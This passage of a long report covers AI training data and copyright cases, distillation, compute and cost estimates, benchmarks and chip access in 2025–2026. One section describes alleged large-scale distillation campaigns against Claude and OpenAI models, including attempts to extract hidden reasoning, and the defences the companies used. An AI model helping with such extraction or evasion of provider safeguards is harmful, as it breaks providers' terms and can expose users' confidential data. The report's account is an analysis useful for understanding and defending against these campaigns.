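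ROSS had invoked the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The court replied that editors could summarise the same legal rule in many ways. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the authors' group Authors Alliance, criticises the court's treatment of merger and argues that the decision does a disservice to fair use. The case now goes back to Delaware for a trial on damages and the remaining issues, although ROSS no longer operates. A group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the cases closest to OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, is still pending.

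### What European courts have decided

European courts have mostly asked whether the copyright exception for text and data mining applies and whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. Two courts answered the second question differently within a week. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures, because the model did not store them. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

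On 11 November the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model contained the lyrics and that the text and data mining exception did not cover such copies. OpenAI could still appeal.

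The facts differed, since one case concerned pictures and the other text that users could easily retrieve. But the Munich reasoning could cause problems for developers who publish weights. If a model contains a song, everyone who downloads the model may receive a copy of the song. A closed developer can put a filter between the model and its users, while an open-weight developer has to prevent memorisation during training, as the Swiss team tried to do with the Goldfish method.

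The Hamburg Higher Regional Court issued a third ruling on 10 December 2025. A photographer had sued LAION, a German non-profit that compiled a large public dataset of links to images and their captions. The court found that the mining exception covered the copying. The agency that displayed the photograph had objected in its terms of use, but the court did not consider an objection in ordinary English machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. Software has since become much better at reading ordinary English, so the same words might count as a valid objection today.

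### What paid text costs

Developers rarely publish what they pay for text, so most known prices come from press reports. In February 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times between $20 million and $25 million a year.

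One year of Amazon's payments to one newspaper would exceed the €13.5 million that the Dutch state has put into GPT-NL in total. GPT-NL's suppliers get half of its licence revenue, so it would have to sell licences worth $40 million a year to pay them $20 million a year.

The comparison makes the American deals look slightly better than they are, because they cover more than training. OpenAI and Amazon also obtained the right to show users the publishers' articles or summaries of them. This includes news published after training ended, which a publisher can charge for every year. Archives give publishers less bargaining power, because a developer that has already trained on them may not need to renew. Dutch suppliers, in principle, keep earning for as long as the model sells.

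The money AI developers pay for text does not necessarily reach the people who wrote it. In a deal that became public in November 2024, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence to an AI company, half of the $5,000 the company would pay, and let each author decide whether to accept. A well-known news publisher can get millions of dollars, but an author with one book in the catalogue gets a few thousand at most.

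### How one model learns from another

Developers can also get training text from another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from material that a large "teacher" model produces. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, describes the usual methods in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Which method a developer can use depends on how much of the teacher it can access.

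If the developer sees only the teacher's answers, the process resembles supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest. This saves a lot of work because people don't have to write the examples. GPT-NL's makers, by comparison, had only about 10,000 handwritten ones. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning steps are especially useful because the student can also learn how to reach a solution.

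A developer who has the teacher's weights can use much more. For every position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the student can learn from the whole list. One common measure of how far apart the two models are is:

loss = Σ *q* log (*q* / *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the teacher gives to a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. For the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while an untrained student gives them 50, 30 and 20. The loss is then about 0.56, and it falls to zero when the two lists match. Ordinary training text would show the student only that "Canberra" came next, while the teacher's list also shows that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Melbourne.

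DeepSeek used this method to merge more than ten specialist models into one. The merged model, called the student, writes its own answer, and training then moves its probabilities towards those of the specialist for that subject, such as the mathematics model for a mathematics problem. The models' vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so saving every probability from every specialist would have taken too much storage. DeepSeek instead saved a compact intermediate result and recomputed the probabilities when needed.

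Nobody could do this with a rival's closed model, because customers of ChatGPT or Claude receive words, not a full list of probabilities. The distillation in DeepSeek's report is therefore between the company's own models. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that frontier developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. But DeepSeek's report does not rule out the use of a rival's answers at an earlier stage. Each specialist first trained on what DeepSeek calls high-quality examples from its field, and the company does not explain where they came from.

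### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that several Chinese developers used their models' answers. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Eleven days later, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's response) with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms. In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, and Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

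The numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
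| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If each exchange averaged a thousand tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 151 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of what DeepSeek used for pretraining. As post-training examples, however, they would outnumber GPT-NL's handwritten set by about 15,000 to one.

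Some exchanges with Claude had uses other than as training examples. According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for its research and engineering, and Zhipu used it to grade and clean data. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, apparently without telling them. If this is right, people who thought they were using a Chinese model sent confidential documents to an American company. Xiaomi, according to Anthropic, gave Claude saved conversations containing names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of users.

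OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot followed on 30 September and was more cautious. The company said it had found a campaign, begun on 1 July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports up to 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July and similar requests from more than 15,000 users in all. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July. It could not tell whether all of those users belonged to one group. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) notes that OpenAI linked only a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

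The US government has taken the US companies' side. In July, the White House science office accused Moonshot of using Claude's output to improve its Kimi K3 model. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming six Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims by late February, and Alibaba did not answer a Chinese newspaper's questions in June.

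*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and notes that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the seven developers. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that Washington uses the issue to get Congress, government agencies and companies to act together. American companies do have an interest in the issue, since Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep export controls on chips. But the public replies mostly deny that distillation is wrong, rather than that it happened.

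It is much harder to tell how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. Researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argue that distillation is effective because each round of training builds on the last, so a developer who copies the result can skip the earlier rounds. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story". He finds the model's practical performance about what one would expect given its 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody outside these companies can test the effect directly by training the same model without the disputed examples.

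The American companies have responded by blocking suspicious requests, closing accounts and asking some customers to prove their identity. Claude now also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, which is less useful for training a student model. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, distillers got 90 to 99 per cent less data. The measures also affect ordinary customers. Some developers had to change their software, and the filters could block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

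### Who can object to distillation

The companies' clearest legal argument is breach of contract. OpenAI's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, with a few exceptions, and most other closed developers have similar rules. But the terms bind only those who agreed to them, and a developer who gets the answers from someone else may never have done so. Suing a company in China is also slow and uncertain. Anthropic also alleges fraud, which would not depend on who owned the answers.

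Copyright would be more powerful because it applies to everyone, but it probably does not protect a model's answers. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025, and a model's answer to a routine question may not have one. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, so the company might not own the copyright even if a court found one.

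Many people have little sympathy for US developers' complaint about Chinese firms. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers face similar charges, and Anthropic has paid $1.5 billion over pirated books. The companies could reply that reading a public web page differs from breaking the terms of a service one has signed up for, but that defence is weaker for the pirated books.

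The ROSS ruling would help OpenAI and Anthropic if their models' answers were protected by copyright, since a student model does much the same job as its teacher and competes with it for customers. But they would have to cite it with care, because in the lawsuits over their own training they argue that a developer may learn from other people's text without a licence, and a Chinese developer could use those arguments against them.

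## How much computation each model uses, and what it buys

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, even when a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Researchers count these calculations in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes during training.

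### Estimating the compute of a training run

A simple rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, they multiply each parameter by an incoming number and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate how to change the parameter.

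The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the total at 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 per cent higher. The difference is probably due to attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it, which the rule leaves out. Engineers usually estimate attention's computation per token as 12 × layers × width × sequence length, where width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Apertus has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and for most of its training it used sequences of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds about 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the estimate to within 1 per cent of the published figure.

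Training compute for a mixture-of-experts model is estimated from its active parameters only. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate 33 times too high. DeepSeek has not published a total, and this estimate covers only pretraining. The estimate is just under the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

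National models use much less computation. GPT-NL has 26 billion parameters and processed 1.9 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project of universities, companies and computing centres, trained Prelude 9B on about 10 trillion tokens. With 9 billion parameters, that model would have needed about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Most closed developers no longer publish such numbers, so outsiders have to estimate them. The best-known estimates, from Epoch AI, are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative.

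| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | 26 billion | 1.9 trillion | 3.0 × 10²³ | Estimate from the rule |
| Prelude 9B | 9 billion | About 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | Estimate from the rule |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Estimate from the rule |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Developers' figure |
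| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Estimate from the rule |
| GPT-5 | Not public | Not public | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |

If these figures are right, xAI used about 1,700 times as much compute as the GPT-NL team. The newest closed models may well have used more than Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest training run of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this.

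Developers also choose how to divide their compute between a larger model and more text. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, suggested that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of training compute. Apertus 70B was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, V4-Pro on about 670 per active parameter and V4-Flash on about 2,500. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this ratio has roughly tripled every year since 2022 among models with published weights. This is probably because Chinchilla's ratio accounts only for the compute used in training. Each active parameter also adds computation every time the model answers a question, so a developer that expects many users does better with a small model trained on a lot of text.

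### Chips, electricity and money

Turning FLOP into a price takes three more numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this calculation:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The Nvidia H800, a chip that many Chinese developers have used, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu put the price of a GPU-hour, one chip for one hour, at $1.50 to $3.

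The main training run of Apertus 70B took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting crashes, downtime and the slow early weeks. That works out at 312 trillion operations a second per chip, nearly a third of the peak speed of chips of that generation. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a team with a working system could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 50% more. At 560 watts per chip module, the run would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as 2,000 households use in a year at 2,500 kilowatt-hours each. This covers only the modules, and excludes cooling, for instance.

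Using more chips shortens a run but wastes some of their capacity. When the Swiss team increased the number of chips from 32 to 4,096, or 128 times as many, the same work ran only about 100 times as fast.

The best-known training cost estimate is for DeepSeek-V3. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this for the full cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek has published neither GPU-hours nor a cost for V4.

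The table applies the same $2 rate to the other models. The Swiss computing centre owns its machine, so the figure for Apertus is only what the chips would have cost to rent.

| Model | GPU-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL | 270,000 | $0.5 million | Estimate: 88 chips for 18 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's figure |
| Apertus 70B | 6 million | $12 million | Developers' GPU-hours |
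| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 to 18 million | $16 million to $36 million | Estimate, with H800 chips |
| Grok 4 | 400 to 940 million | $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion | Estimate from a speculative FLOP figure |

The last two rows are rough estimates. V4-Pro would be cheaper if DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at lower precision, and xAI did not train on H800s.

### What the price of the final run leaves out

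Half a million dollars in rent for GPT-NL's final training run, the one that produces the released model, is about 3 or 4 per cent of the €13.5 million that the Dutch state has put into the project. Most of the money must have gone on other things, such as paying the 25 people who built the model and collected its text.

Denain and Wu found that companies also spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the companies' released models had cost to train and compared this with their earlier estimate for OpenAI.

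| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic training data and on models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for example, would cut its share to about 12 per cent. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

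Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and avoid many failed experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

Even successful training runs include some failures. During V4's training the loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the experts and to the step that assigns tokens to experts. They capped the extreme values and, after each jump, switched for a time to a safer method that took about 20 per cent longer. The Swiss team expected some part of its machine to fail every few hours, so it saved the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, to limit the work lost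 in a crash.

The rule of thumb also ignores post-training, which used to take a small share of compute. Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance think tank GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67 per cent to 7. Reinforcement learning takes especially large amounts of compute because the model has to write out many attempts at each task, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If SemiAnalysis is right, an estimate based on parameters and pretraining tokens now misses most of the compute the two companies use for training.

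Frontier companies spend far more on salaries as well as on compute. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about one twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. From press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training its models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of that spending goes to serving customers rather than training models.

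The hourly rent also doesn't show what the machine costs to buy. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $30,000 each, the 4,096 chips for Apertus would cost $123 million, about ten times the rent for the main run. The owner can use them for years afterwards, but someone has to pay for them up front.

### How developers save computation

DeepSeek's engineers have worked hard to get more from each chip. Three of their methods reduce cost the most, and other developers use versions of all three.

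A mixture of experts saves the most arithmetic. In each layer of V4-Pro, the model scores 384 experts for every token and sends the token to six of them. One more expert handles every token. The experts are spread across many chips, which may sit idle while tokens travel between them. DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups so that a chip can work on one group while the data for the next arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary requests, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

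Less precise numbers can save time as well as memory. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. An H800 chip manages 1,513 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, about 50 per cent more than at 16. Rounding can make a model worse, so DeepSeek rounded the experts' weights to 4 bits during post-training to let the model learn to work with the rounded values. For now, 4-bit weights mainly save memory, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future chips could multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones about a third more efficiently.

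Compressed attention matters most for long texts. When a model writes a new token, it normally compares it with every earlier token, so a token at the end of a million-token document needs a million comparisons in every layer. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the document's length, so a text ten times as long takes a hundred times as many. The model also stores data about each earlier token in a memory cache.

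Nearly all of V4's layers alternate between two ways of avoiding this. Some merge every four earlier tokens into one entry, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million tokens, and use only the 1,024 most relevant, which a quick search picks out. The others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all of the roughly 7,800 that remain. Both kinds also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

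Compressed attention is the main reason V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent of the operations per token of its predecessor, V3.2, at a million tokens of context. By DeepSeek's estimate, it also needs only 10 per cent of the cache. V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the operations and 7 per cent of the cache. These savings apply only to very long texts. A short question leaves little to compress, and V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters where V3.2 had 37 billion, so it probably needs more computation than V3.2 to answer one. Compressed attention would help an office a lot if it wants a model to search thousands of pages of case files, but hardly at all if it wants help with short emails.

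### What extra compute buys

Comparing DeepSeek's two V4 models is close to a controlled experiment on compute. The company trained them in almost the same way, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but Pro took about four times as much compute because it has more active parameters. DeepSeek tested both before post-training, which could have changed the results.

| Test | What the model has to do | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
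|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | Recall facts from memory | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions from memory | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard multiple-choice exam questions | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| DROP | Answer questions about a given passage | 88.6 | 88.7 |
| CMath | Solve Chinese school mathematics problems | 93.6 | 90.9 |

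The larger model scores far higher on tests of factual knowledge, but hardly better on questions about a passage it is given, and slightly worse on one set of school mathematics problems. The lack of improvement is partly because both models score around 90 on the easier tests, which leaves little room for gains. But the results also fit the view of GPT-NL's makers that a model needs less stored knowledge when it works from a reliable source.

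Computation used when answering can replace some of the computation used in training. After post-training, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning problems when DeepSeek let it write out longer chains of reasoning, but it still trailed Pro in knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. Using longer chains of reasoning in place of more training moves part of the cost from the developer to whoever runs the model.

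Training compute is a poor guide to quality when comparing models from different developers. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 in December 2025 with about a fifth of that compute. Grok 4, released five months before V3.2, scored 147 with more than a hundred times V3.2's compute, and their margins of error overlap. GPT-5 scored 150, probably with much less compute than Grok 4.

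The companies that reach a level of capability first need extra compute to find out by experiment what works. Later developers benefit from better methods and data, and may benefit from distillation. Much of the leaders' spending therefore buys a head start, and its value depends on how quickly others catch up.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by counting the months between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same test score. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, gives the example of o1-preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached several of the same scores, so the lag was about 4.3 months.

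According to the analysis, this method works properly only if every important model has been tested. If the first closed model to reach a score was never tested, the measured gap will be too short. The method also leaves out scores that no open model has reached yet, which may turn out to have the longest lags.

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro lagged by three to six months on standard reasoning tests. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on these tests but scored slightly below GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Estimates based on other tests give different lags.

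| Source | What it compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning tests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | Its general index | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI (September 2026) | Assembling furniture from photos | Several | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI (October 2026) | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal website that tracks the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put V4-Pro only 2.2 months behind in June 2026. The site matched it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, rather than Anthropic's best. Both figures for V4-Pro can be right, since each compares it with a different closed model on different tests.

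The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed like a Claude model from February 2026 on short tasks and like one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

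Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, reached the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This gap covers only cybersecurity, where closed models made unusually large jumps in 2026, but the press has sometimes taken it for a general one. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes it as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

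Scores in points are even harder to interpret. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47. That 18-point gap does not correspond to any fixed amount of time. Some of it comes from stronger American models, and some from tests that Artificial Analysis had added in the preceding weeks, on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months if Chinese developers lose access to chips and to rival models' answers.

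When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. These counts probably flatter K3, because a developer can pick tests that suit its model.

A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do someone's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

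### How national models compare

Most of these tests are weak evidence of whether a model can summarise a German policy document, which a ministry needs to know. The innovations department of Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, built a benchmark for this purpose. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports how 39 models performed on ten German-language datasets that tested summarising texts, answering questions and extracting topics. The team also measured how often the models made things up and how much energy they used, and examined how open their makers were and how well their answers fitted the values of the German constitution. It built some of the datasets itself and kept them private so that no model could have been trained on the answers.

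No model came first on everything MÖVE tested, and size alone was a poor predictor of quality. DeepSeek similarly found that making a model larger barely helped when the answer was in the passage. Dalerci and colleagues also warn against preferring a German model on the assumption that it must be better at German, a habit they have seen in German public offices. But MÖVE leaves out programming and long multi-step tasks, where a frontier model's lead probably matters more.

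Apertus's makers say it is the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and beats some larger developers' open-weight models in several settings. It compares less well with DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which used less than half the compute of Apertus 70B, by the estimate above, and which, according to DeepSeek, matches closed models from late 2025 on reasoning. But the Swiss team gave priority to covering many languages and respecting data owners' objections.

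GPT-NL's results depend on text as well as compute. Apertus-8B, which beat it on the four Dutch tests in EuroEval, used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, only two and a half times as much as GPT-NL. It was also trained on far more text for its size, about 1,900 tokens per parameter against GPT-NL's 73. With the compute it had, the Dutch team could have trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6 trillion tokens, but it was allowed to use only 540 billion.

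## Where the chips come from and who pays

The Dutch team trained GPT-NL on 88 chips. DeepSeek probably needed a few thousand for V4-Pro, and the leading American companies have far more. How many chips a developer can get depends on who owns them, who pays and, for Chinese companies, what the US government allows. National projects mostly apply for time on public supercomputers. Chinese open-weight developers combine old stock, rented machines and Chinese-made chips, while American frontier companies sign contracts for data centres, many of which haven't been built yet.

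### Time on a public supercomputer

Governments pay for supercomputers mainly for scientific work such as climate modelling and simulating new materials. Research teams usually submit written proposals, which reviewers rank, and the supercomputing centre grants the best ones computing hours to use within a fixed period. Teams send their calculations to a queue as separate jobs. Scheduling software starts each job when enough chips are free and stops it when its time runs out, even if it hasn't finished.

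A supercomputing centre that usually serves many groups with short calculations has to work differently for a large language model, which needs a big part of the machine for months. The Swiss centre, CSCS, granted the Apertus team time on Alps, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips. The 70-billion-parameter model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them, up to 38 per cent of the machine. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the Apertus runs the most significant computing job on Alps so far.

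CSCS had set aside about 1,500 of Alps's four-chip computers, more than half the machine, for machine learning. There it created a queue for very large jobs, with spare computers ready to replace broken ones, and raised the time limit to 48 hours per job. A 90-day run still takes at least 45 consecutive jobs. Once a job had started properly, it queued the next one, and it saved the model a few minutes before its time ran out.

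Software caused as much trouble as scheduling. Training speed swung widely at first, partly because the shared file storage was slow and partly because Nvidia's driver had a fault. A bug in the Linux operating system crashed whole computers until engineers patched it. CSCS postponed updates on the computers training Apertus while updating the others, and it let the Apertus engineers change the software on their part of the machine. CSCS is a partner in Apertus, and an outside team with an ordinary grant would probably have found this support harder to get.

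Other European projects use machines that the EU helped to pay for. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B was trained on 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. A model with 32 billion parameters is already in training. Portugal's national model, Amália, which universities and research institutions launched in July 2026, had access to Deucalion in Portugal and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to CNA.

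The budgets of these projects look small partly because they exclude the cost of the computers. Amália received €5.5 million, about $6.3 million, from the EU's recovery fund. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 200 chips and leave nothing for staff. GPT-NL's €13.5 million would buy about 500. The EU set up the recovery fund after the pandemic and planned to close it in 2026. Portugal's prime minister promised at the launch to keep investing heavily in Amália, but later versions will need another source of money.

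India subsidises private builders instead. In April 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. That is three times what the main run of Apertus 70B used. The chips belong to commercial data-centre companies, and the state pays part of the rent. India gets a model without building a supercomputer, but it has to pay again for every new training run.

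In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five public "AI gigafactories" and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, nine times as many as Alps. Private investors are supposed to pay most of the cost, and they will presumably want much of the capacity for paying customers.

### Nvidia chips under export controls

Chinese developers can often afford chips that they are not allowed to buy. The United States restricted the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a slightly weaker chip that stayed just within the limits, and the US government took about a year to ban it too. *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, by Swanson and Tobin, describes how Chinese companies stockpiled H800s before the ban, and quotes a RAND adviser as saying, "You can't control what's already there." DeepSeek already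 had at least 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, by 2021, and it trained V3 on H800s.

US policy has gone back and forth since then. In July 2025 the White House again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, another weakened chip, and it later permitted the stronger H200. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, still need a licence. Smugglers also bring banned chips into China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* put the value of those that entered between April and July 2025 at $1 billion.

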